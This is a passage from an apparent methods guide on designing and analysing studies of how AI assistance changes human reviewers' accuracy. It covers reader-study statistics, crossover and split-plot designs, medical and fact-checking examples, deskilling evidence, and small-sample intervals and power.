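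The *Obuchowski–Rockette method* analyses these areas. In its model, each area is the sum of an overall mean, the effect of the arm, the reader's skill, the reader's extra benefit in that arm, and an error. The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, and an easy set raises all the scores together. The method uses three covariances between errors:

- Cov₁, for the same reader in different arms
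- Cov₂, for different readers in the same arm
- Cov₃, for different readers in different arms

Researchers can estimate them with the *jackknife*, which recalculates every area with one case left out at a time. In the version that Hillis and Schartz describe, the variance of the difference between arms is

(2/*R*)[σ²(reader by arm) + σ²(error) − Cov₁ + (*R* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

For a simple average such as recall, this is the same as the earlier formula, with Cov₂ − Cov₃ equal to the case-by-arm variance divided by the number of cases.

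The *Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method* instead uses the jackknife to turn each area into a set of values, one per case, and then applies a standard analysis of variance. Hillis and Schartz explain that it is equivalent to the Obuchowski–Rockette method for crossed designs if both estimate the areas and errors in the same way, but that the Obuchowski–Rockette method covers more designs.

Both methods require a decision about how far the conclusions should extend. If reviewers are *random*, the study treats them as a sample and draws conclusions about similar reviewers in general. If they are *fixed*, the conclusions cover only the people who took part. Hillis and Schartz show how much this matters with data from five radiologists who read two types of heart scan for 114 patients. They calculated how many patients a new study with five radiologists would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference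 of 0.05 in the area:

| Conclusions apply to | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| These radiologists, any similar patients | 126 |
| Any similar radiologists, these patients | 166 |
| Any similar radiologists and patients | 213 |

With only three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough to support conclusions about both radiologists and patients in general, but with eight radiologists, 134 patients would be enough.

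Treating reviewers as fixed is reasonable for a company whose ten reviewers will do all its checking. In the constructed example, it reduces the standard error from 0.039 to 0.032. But this analysis cannot support a claim that assistance helps reviewers in general. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers often don't state which claim they are making, and recommend at least four reviewers for the general one.

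### Giving groups of reviewers different cases

A crossed design is demanding because every reviewer has to judge every case twice. In one kind of *split-plot design*, researchers divide both reviewers and cases into groups, and each reviewer judges only their own group's cases, in both arms.

Suppose the organisers of the constructed example form two groups of five reviewers and give each group a different set of 60 buggy changes. The study then covers 120 bugs with no extra work for any reviewer, and the standard error falls from 0.039 to 0.037. If the organisers instead divide the original 60 bugs between the groups, each reviewer does half the work, but the standard error rises to 0.047. Giving the groups different cases is most attractive when cases are cheap to prepare and reviewers' time is expensive.

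Another kind of split-plot design assigns each reviewer to one arm and uses the same cases in both. Researchers need it when reviewers cannot work in both arms, for example because they are trained for only one. In the planning example with heart scans, this design required 20 radiologists and 135 patients to match the power of a crossed design with 8 radiologists and 134 patients.

### Prostate scans and 61 readers

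*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used the split-plot design with 61 readers from 53 medical centres in 17 countries. Eighteen of the readers were still in training. Of the 360 scans, 122 came from men with clinically significant cancer.

The researchers divided readers and scans at random into six substudies, balancing them for readers' experience, the hospitals the scans came from and the share with cancer. Each substudy had 60 scans and 8 to 11 readers. This design required 3,660 readings per arm, compared with 21,960 if every reader had read every scan. Readers saw half their scans with the AI and half without, then switched after a four-week break. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each patient a score from 1 to 10.

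| | Unassisted | Assisted | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.033 (0.018 to 0.049) |
| Recall | 94.3% | 96.8% | 2.5 points (1.1 to 3.9) |
| False alarm rate | 53.3% | 49.9% | −3.4 points (−6.0 to −0.8) |

The analysis used the Obuchowski–Rockette method. Recall rose and false alarms fell, so readers did not simply flag more scans. The AI alone did better, with an area under the curve of 0.947, but it had already performed well on scans from the same collection, and its advantage might be smaller on scans from other collections.

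A single substudy would have been too small to distinguish a gain of 0.033 from no gain. It had about as many readers and cases as the constructed example has reviewers and bugs, and its standard error would have been about 0.019, or √6 times that of the whole study.

Self-described experts, who had read more than 1,000 prostate scans and read over 200 a year, gained 0.018 in area with the AI, while the other readers gained 0.053. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for their difference is about 0.005 to 0.065. Twilt and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory, so the evidence that less experienced readers benefited more is only suggestive. Less experienced readers with the AI also had a larger average area than experts without it, though they still differed considerably from one another.

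The overall result limits how much individual readers' gains could have varied. The standard error of the average gain was about 0.008. Even if all of that error came from differences between the 61 readers, the standard deviation of their true gains would be 0.008 × √61, or about 0.06. The real figure is probably lower, because the choice of scans also contributed to the error. But a standard deviation even half that large would mean that the AI made some readers worse.

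The AI's influence also varied across scans. No reader changed their verdict on about a third of the scans, while as many as seven did on others. Across all 3,660 pairs of readings, readers changed from negative to positive in 278 and from positive to negative in 330.

### How much individual gains vary

*Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports every reader's results. Twelve dentists with up to three years' experience looked for tooth decay in 402 X-rays, with and without AI. With AI, average recall rose from 67.4% to 82.4%, while the false alarm rate stayed just under 3%. The published interval for the 15-point gain is 9.8 to 20.2 points. A paired *t*-test on the twelve dentists' gains gives a wider interval, 8.6 to 21.4 points, so the published one may be slightly too narrow.

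All twelve dentists had higher recall with the AI, but their gains ranged from 5 to 37 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Chance explains little of this spread, because each dentist judged 447 decayed teeth in each arm. The dentist who gained most had the lowest unassisted recall, 38%, and the four next lowest gained 11 to 30 points. With the AI, every dentist's recall was between 75% and 88%. The AI's own recall was 79%, so it seems to have brought the weaker dentists up to roughly its own level.

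In smaller studies, chance makes reviewers look more different than they are. In the constructed example, true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points and the chance error in each reviewer's measured gain has a standard deviation of about 8, so measured gains would have a standard deviation of about 11. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each measured gain towards the average, and moving less precise ones further. A measured gain of 35 points would be corrected to about 23.5.

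### Whether anyone can predict who benefits

It would be useful to know in advance which reviewers to give assistance to. *Regression to the mean*, the tendency for an unusually bad score to be followed by a more ordinary one, can make the weakest reviewers appear to benefit most even when they don't. Suppose ten reviewers all have a true recall of 50% without assistance and 65% with it. By luck, one of them scores 40% in the unassisted arm and another scores 60%. If both then score 65% with assistance, the first seems to gain 25 points and the second only 5.

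In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) avoided this error with *split sampling*, which measures skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. They studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays. After shrinkage, the effect of AI on radiologists' average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4 points, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, their average error ranged from 6 to 14 points.

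With split sampling, unassisted error did not significantly predict benefit. When the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong but spurious relationship, with each extra point of unassisted error associated with about a third of a point more benefit. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict benefit either, even when combined in one model. The radiologists with higher predicted gains actually gained 0.07 points, compared with 0.09 for the others.

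These results seem to conflict with those for dentists and prostate readers, possibly because the chest X-ray AI gave little benefit on average, so there was less to predict. Regression to the mean can explain only a small part of the dentists' pattern, because each dentist judged many teeth.

A newer analysis suggests that skill matters once researchers also consider calibration. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used a larger set of 227 radiologists from the same project, again with split sampling. On average, AI raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Unassisted accuracy alone was not a significant predictor of the gain (*p* = 0.052). When Martin included calibration, measured as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, both mattered:

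- A radiologist one standard deviation less accurate than average gained about 0.7 points more from AI.
- A radiologist one standard deviation better calibrated than average gained about 0.5 points more.

By these estimates, a less accurate but well-calibrated radiologist would gain about 1.7 points, while a more accurate but poorly calibrated one would lose about 0.7. Plausibly, people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. The evidence is still tentative, because the calibration result was no longer significant with a standard ten-bin measure of calibration error (*p* = 0.24), and neither result was significant among 140 radiologists whom Martin selected to approximate the sample of Yu and colleagues.

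The AI's own accuracy on a case predicted the effect of assistance much better than any characteristic of the radiologist did. Yu and colleagues found that when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, assistance increased their error by 17 points. This finding is useful for judging AI systems but not for deciding when to show their advice, since nobody knows at the time how wrong the AI is.

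The effect of AI assistance can vary with the AI's confidence, which is visible before the review. In the main analysis of 227 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI assistance did not improve diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Assistance improved diagnoses when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened them when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions, although both came from the same X-ray.

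Agarwal and colleagues also report that assistance helped when radiologists had been uncertain without it and did harm when they had been confident that a finding was absent. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker because they used the same unassisted reading to classify the radiologist as confident and as the baseline for measuring harm, so regression to the mean could explain part of it.

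Reviewers also differ in how they use AI at work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. These figures show how much radiologists relied on the AI but not who was right to do so, because radiologists who often reject its findings may be stubborn or may be good at spotting its false alarms.

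Because reliable predictors are lacking, Yu and colleagues suggest testing how each radiologist responds to AI before deciding whether to provide it. Such tests would have to be long. In the constructed example, measuring one reviewer's gain with a standard error of 3 points would take about 450 buggy changes, each judged both with and without the critique.

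## Order, practice and lasting change in reviewers

A reviewer who judges hundreds of changes, with and without assistance, will probably judge differently by the end. If the assisted work comes later, any improvement along the way can look like a benefit of the assistance.

### Five effects that are easy to confuse

- *Practice at the task* makes people better at finding errors, whether or not they have help.
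- *Learning to use the tool* makes the help itself more useful, for example because reviewers discover which of the critic's warnings to ignore.
- *Memory of cases* makes a second reading of the same case easier.
- *Carry-over* is an effect of assisted work on the unassisted work that follows it. A reviewer may go on looking for a kind of bug that the critic pointed out, or may have got out of the habit of searching.
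- A *lasting change in skill* is a gain or loss in unassisted performance that remains long after the assistance has gone.

In a *parallel-group design*, each reviewer works either with AI assistance or without it. In a *crossover design*, each reviewer works both ways, usually with a break in between called a *washout*. *Counterbalancing* means that a randomly chosen half of the reviewers start with assistance and the other half start without it. Some studies instead ask reviewers to judge each case unaided and then show them the AI's output in the same sitting.

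| | Parallel groups | Counterbalanced crossover with washout | Unaided, then aided in one sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at the task | Same opportunity in both arms | Cancels out | Small, as the readings are minutes apart |
| Learning to use the tool | Part of the measured benefit | Part of the measured benefit | Part of the measured benefit |
| Memory of cases | None if each case appears once | Weakened by the break and balanced between arms | At full strength, and counted as benefit |
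| Carry-over | None | Biases the estimate | Possible from one case to the next |
| Lasting change in skill | Needs a later unassisted test | Looks like carry-over | Needs a later test and a control group |

Parallel groups have the fewest of these problems but, as calculated earlier, need many more reviewers. A washout gives reviewers time to forget individual cases, but they will still remember a useful technique. To rule out memory of cases entirely, researchers can give each reviewer different cases in the two periods and swap the two sets between arms for half the reviewers.

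Reading unaided and then aided gives every reviewer a second look, which might reveal some errors even without AI. A control group that takes its second look unaided would show how many errors are found this way. Reviewers may also read less carefully than usual the first time if they know that help is coming, as seems to have happened in the trial with kidney specialists.

### The crossover estimate

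Suppose assistance adds τ to recall, a period of practice adds π, and earlier assistance adds λ to the unassisted work that follows. For reviewers who start unassisted, the assisted score minus the unassisted score is τ + π. For those who start assisted, it is τ − π − λ. The standard estimate for this 2×2 design (two orders and two periods) is the average of the two:

½[(τ + π) + (τ − π − λ)] = τ − λ/2

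Practice cancels out, but half of any carry-over remains.

In the constructed example, recall was 50% without the critique and 65% with it. Suppose all ten reviewers had worked unassisted first, the critique really added only 5 points and practice added the other 10. The organisers would see a 15-point gain, and two-thirds of it would have nothing to do with AI. Counterbalancing would reveal this:

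| Recall | First period | Second period | Assisted minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers start unassisted | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Five reviewers start assisted | 55% | 60% | −5 points |

The average of +15 and −5 is 5 points, the true benefit. Half the difference between them is 10 points, the effect of practice. The average must weight the two orders equally, even if they have different numbers of reviewers. If seven reviewers had started unassisted and three assisted, a simple average over all ten would give 9 points instead of 5.

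Now suppose that people who start with the critique learn something from it that raises their later unassisted score by 4 points. They score 64% in the second period, and the estimate falls from 5 points to 3. A harmful carry-over, such as losing the habit of searching, would make the assistance look better than it is.

Carry-over is hard to detect. The usual test adds up each reviewer's two scores and compares the totals between the two orders, so differences in skill between the groups affect the result. With five reviewers in each order and the variation assumed earlier for the constructed example, the standard error of that comparison is about 14 points, far too large to detect a 4-point effect. Researchers also should not use the test to decide whether to discard the second period, because a chance imbalance in skill can produce a significant result and also distort the first-period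 comparison they would then rely on. If serious carry-over is likely, it is better to use parallel groups from the start.

### Three reader studies

In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues (2025) had four readers judge 434 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The break reduced memory of the images, but no reader started with AI, so any improvement from practice counts as a benefit of AI. Average recall rose from 89.2% to 90.0%, the false alarm rate fell from 42.8% to 37.8% and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.780 to 0.806. A trainee had the largest gain in area, from 0.741 to 0.814, and might well have improved without AI. The abstract describes the improvements as statistically significant, but the results table lists what appear to be p-values between 0.14 and 0.31. A paired *t*-test on the four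 readers' areas also gives a p-value of about 0.3.

Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) used the one-sitting design in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. Six radiologists read 375 chest X-rays unaided and then with one of two settings of an AI system, a sensitive one that marked more places and a stricter one. A month later they did the same with the other setting. The researchers randomized the order of the settings, but everyone read unaided first within each session. They acknowledge that their analysis did not control for repeated exposure or reading order.

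| Opacities in the lungs | Recall, unaided → aided | False alarm rate, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|
| Session with the sensitive setting | 88.7% → 92.0% | 45.2% → 47.7% |
| Session with the stricter setting | 87.9% → 91.1% | 40.9% → 42.7% |

Recall and false alarms both rose, but a second look alone could have caused both increases. The paper's main conclusion is that the stricter setting led to fewer false alarms than the sensitive one, 42.7% against 47.7%. But the same readers' false alarm rates already differed by 4.3 points before they saw either setting's marks, so only about 0.7 points of the 5-point difference can be due to the settings.

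The third study, *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), was counterbalanced. Three radiologists wrote reports on 50 X-rays twice, with and without an AI that suggested text as they typed, and the assisted report was equally likely to come first or second. There was no formal washout, so a radiologist could remember wording the AI had suggested and reuse it unaided, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller. The main outcome was writing time rather than errors caught. Average time fell by 8% with the AI, from 114 to 105 seconds (*p* = 0.08), but one radiologist was 27% faster with it and another was 9% slower.

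Counterbalancing does not prevent regression to the mean when reports are grouped by how long they took in one condition. Pellegrini and colleagues also report a significant time saving of 18% on "complex" reports, which they defined as those that had taken longest to write without AI. Regression to the mean would produce some saving on these reports even if the AI had no effect. It would also explain why the reports that had been quick without AI took 13% longer with it, although that increase was not significant.

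### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind is one of the few on AI oversight that followed a pool of reviewers as it gained experience. The cases were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model had given to real users. The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters. The researchers ran the assistant, also a version of Gemini, 50 times on each sentence. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

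In the first wave, 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without help. Their individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, while the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3%. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone.

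The second wave tested whether assistance could improve people's verdicts on the difficult sentences. It had ten parallel arms, one unassisted and nine with different forms of help, and an average of 72 people in each. Nobody took part in more than one arm, and the arms ran at the same time, so neither memory nor carry-over between arms could affect the comparison. Three of the arms show the main pattern:

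| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | All | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

Showing raters evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but it also led them to accept the AI's mistakes (over-reliance). When the AI was wrong, showing a verdict with a confidence score did similar harm, while a verdict alone had no statistically significant effect. Raters scored 64.9% with a form of debate in which one AI output argued for each answer, slightly below the unassisted arm. Debate gave raters twice as much text as any other form of help, and the model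 had not been trained to argue both sides.

The paper gives the unassisted arm's score as 69.3% in a chart but 67.3% in the appendices. Evidence therefore seems to add 4 points by the first figure or 6 by the second. The lower figure is probably right, because it matches the scores for sentences the AI got right and sentences it got wrong.

Jain and colleagues then collected more verdicts from people who had the evidence. Using these people's majority vote for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%.

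In the third wave, about 471 people in each of four arms judged all 1,918 sentences. Unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences they scored 74.1%, and evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The fullest assistance, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). The researchers conclude that raters had improved with practice and no longer benefited from the help.

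### Whether practice explains the change

Comparisons within a wave are fairly sound because the arms ran side by side. Comparisons between waves are much weaker because raters were not randomly assigned to be novices or veterans. The third wave drew on the same pool, but the people who stayed may have been the better raters. Some had also done fact-checking for other teams. Because people could take part in more than one arm, an "unassisted" rater in the third wave might have learned from the assistant earlier, which would be carry-over rather than just practice. Following the same individuals across waves would help separate improvement from changes in who took part, but the paper reports only averages for each wave.

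The evidence that quoted sources stopped helping is also weaker than it looks. Their effect was significant in the second wave but not in the third, which does not show that the effect changed. The estimated benefit, in log-odds, was 0.31 in the second wave and apparently 0.11 in the third. If the standard errors were about 0.14 and 0.11, the p-value for the difference is roughly 0.26, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence that the fullest assistance became harmful is stronger, since it had scored slightly above the unassisted arm in the second wave.

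The 91.3% result has a similar problem. Jain and colleagues compared it with 89.3%, a figure based on unassisted raters from the first wave. They had opened the later round to everyone who had taken part before, so the assisted raters were more experienced, as the paper acknowledges. The appendices contain a fairer comparison from the third wave, where the same procedure gave 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with evidence, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918.

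There is stronger evidence that sending difficult sentences to people improves accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked best on the first wave's verdicts, and choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate the gain. But the same cut-off also worked in the third wave, where new verdicts from unassisted raters raised accuracy to 90.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The third wave reused the earlier sentences and AI verdicts, so the cut-off still needs to be tested on new sentences.

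The second wave compared nine forms of help with the unassisted arm. After a standard correction for that many comparisons, the over-reliance caused by reasoning and verdicts (*p* < 0.001) would remain significant, but the effect of evidence (*p* = 0.023) would not. Evidence was not significantly better than most of the other forms of help. An experiment in the appendices is a partial replication. Different raters, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, scored 68.9% unassisted and 72.4% with evidence. The gain of 3.5 points was in the same direction but not significant (*p* = 0.35), and the assisted group worked a week later than the unassisted one.

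These results make it likely that showing a verdict with reasoning leads people to repeat the AI's errors. They support less strongly the claim that evidence helps novices, and they don't explain why the benefit seemed to disappear.

### Colonoscopy without AI after routine AI use

Reviewers who work with AI every day might also get worse at working without it, which is known as *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps during bowel examinations, then switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the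 three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations at first (226 of 795) and in 22.4% later (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result.

Critics proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Johan Hulleman told Michigan Public (2025) that three months seemed a very short time to lose a skill built up over 26 years, and suggested that differences between the patients could partly explain the result. Zhou (2025) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in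 Colonoscopy* that the study had not measured how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

The study's data give some support to the idea that the patients had changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. In an earlier randomized trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain both low figures, although a large loss of skill could too.

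Detection also fell more among the five female doctors (15.1 points) than among the 14 men (2.9 points, with an interval from an 8.0-point fall to a 2.3-point rise). The statistical model allowed doctors to differ in skill but not in how much their detection changed, so the interval for the overall drop is probably too narrow.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, if the loss is real, trials in which people alternate between AI and unaided work may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unaided arm may perform worse than it would have if nobody had used AI. This is the harmful carry-over in the crossover calculation. In a reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials that pay close attention to changes over time.

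A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
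|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any bad habit might have faded. The Norwegian doctors also all went through the phases in the same order. For the less experienced ones, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

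In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained without it. This suggests that training with AI may have a lasting benefit, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Randomized evidence on skill

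*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the *skilling effect* as the difference between how well people decide unaided after repeated assistance and how well they would have decided if they had never had it. A negative value means deskilling. A before-and-after study cannot measure this directly, because it has no comparison group that never had AI assistance.

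Randomized experiments do have such a group, but most of them concern students learning something new. Their results point in different directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several:

- Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people access to an AI assistant. Those people later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later.
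- In trials with 1,222 participants by a team led by Liu, assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.
- Barcaui tested 120 people without warning 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally.

How people used the AI may explain some of the disagreement. The gains in the first experiment were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and the losses in the second among those who asked for solutions. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for solutions may already have been weaker or less motivated. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who requested help with logic puzzles did worse after the help was removed.

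Experiments that vary the assistance itself give better evidence. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' practice in mathematics but lowered their later unaided scores. A tutor designed to guide the students largely prevented this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that restricting direct answers can preserve learning, but that it remains a challenge to raise later unaided performance above that of people who never had AI.

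Evidence on checking is scarcer. *Epistemic Transfer* also describes research on checking in which AI gave people an immediate benefit. Their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI fell over the weeks. Karny and colleagues, by contrast, found an immediate benefit with no detectable loss or gain afterwards. None of these experiments shows whether expert reviewers lose a skill they already have, which is different from students failing to acquire one.

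### Designing a study that allows for learning

The simplest precaution is to train reviewers, both with and without the tool, until their performance stops improving. Organisers should judge this from the group's average, because an individual can seem to have levelled off by chance. One reviewer's recall on 30 buggy changes has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Results obtained after this training apply to experienced users, so a team that wants to know how new users will fare should also report performance during training.

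Learning may continue during the study, so researchers should record the order in which each reviewer judged the cases and add the logarithm of the trial number, and its interaction with assistance, to the mixed-effects model. A positive interaction means the benefit of assistance grows, perhaps because people learn to use the tool, while a negative one means it shrinks, as it would if practice made the help unnecessary. Each reviewer should see the cases in a different random order, because otherwise a run of hard cases near the end would look like fatigue.

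The AI tool must also stay the same during the study. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, an improvement in the AI's critiques can look like an improvement in the reviewers. Researchers should use one version throughout, or save the AI's output for every case in advance. They should run a new comparison to evaluate a later version.

Measuring a lasting change in skill requires a later test on new cases. Suppose the organisers of the constructed example randomly assign a larger set of reviewers to work for a month with or without the critic. They then test everyone, and a random half of each group uses the critic during the test.

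| Recall in the test | Tested unassisted | Tested assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Worked unassisted for a month | 58% | 68% |
| Worked assisted for a month | 54% | 72% |

The skilling effect is 54% minus 58%, a loss of 4 points. The long-run benefit of adopting the critic is 72% minus 58%, or 14 points. Testing only the critic's regular users would give a benefit of 18 points, because their unaided recall has fallen, while testing only newcomers would give 10, because they have not yet learned to use it.

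The 4-point loss matters only if reviewers sometimes have to work without the critic, or if they need the same skill to notice when the critic is wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Review teams could do the same, and the unaided sessions would also show whether reviewers' skills were declining.

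## Small samples

A well-designed study can still be too small to answer its question. Recall is estimated only from the faulty cases, and there can be very few of these even when a study has hundreds of reviews. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked court files for seven kinds of defect, with or without AI help. Each arm produced 204 reviews, but only six were of a file that did not document who had owned the debt. Reviewers in each arm caught this defect in three of the six.

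### Intervals for a handful of errors

Reviewers who catch three of six errors have a recall of 50%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. If true recall were 12%, reviewers would catch three or more of the six errors about 2.5% of the time, so 12% is the lower limit. The upper limit is the recall at which they would catch three or fewer 2.5% of the time.

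The usual *normal interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It fails in small samples because its standard error comes from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. When reviewers catch every error, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The interval is also symmetric, so it can extend beyond 100%.

The *Wilson interval* instead calculates the standard error separately for each possible true rate, and includes every rate that is within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed one. For an observed proportion *p* and *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

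[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Errors caught | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 10% to 90% | 19% to 81% | 12% to 88% |
| 5 of 6 | 54% to 113% | 44% to 97% | 36% to 99.6% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 30 of 60 | 37% to 63% | 38% to 62% | 37% to 63% |

In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), normal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson intervals usually came within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, though they fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations. Exact intervals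 almost always reached 95%, but they are wider than necessary on average. The Wilson interval is a good default, and the exact interval is better when it is important that intervals not be too narrow. Both assume independent verdicts, so both are too narrow when several verdicts come from the same reviewer or concern the same case.

### How many cases a comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if the true difference has a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. To compare two catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of independent buggy cases needed in each arm is about

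*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing 60% recall from 70% takes 356 buggy cases per arm. With 60 per arm, as in the smallest version of the constructed example, power would be about 21%. If bugs occurred naturally in 5% of changes, a study would need about 7,100 changes per arm to include 356 buggy ones, which is one reason researchers plant errors.

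Clustering raises the required sample size, and pairing usually lowers it. The middle rows of the table include the design effect, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.05 among verdicts by the same reviewer.

| Design for telling 60% recall from 70% | Size needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Independent verdicts on different bugs | 356 bugs per arm |
| Each reviewer judges 20 bugs in one arm | 695 verdicts per arm, from 35 reviewers |
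| Each reviewer judges 60 bugs in one arm | 1,407 verdicts per arm, from 24 reviewers |
| Both arms judge the same bugs and disagree on 20% of them | 155 bugs, each judged once per arm |

If the two arms' verdicts on the same bug were unrelated, they would disagree on 46% of bugs, and pairing would not reduce the sample size needed. The figure of 155 also does not account for differences between reviewers.

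### Power by simulation

No simple formula covers a study with missing verdicts, unequal groups and a mixed-effects model. Researchers can instead simulate the study, and Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, provides a collection of examples in the programming language R. For a study of oversight, the steps are:

1. Choose the recall to assume in each arm, and how much reviewers' skill, cases' difficulty and the benefit of assistance vary.
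2. Draw a random set of reviewers and cases from those assumptions, and generate the verdicts that the planned design would collect.
3. Analyse these verdicts exactly as planned, and record the estimate, the p-value and whether the model ran properly.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of runs with a significant result is the power.
5. Change the numbers of reviewers and cases until the power is high enough.
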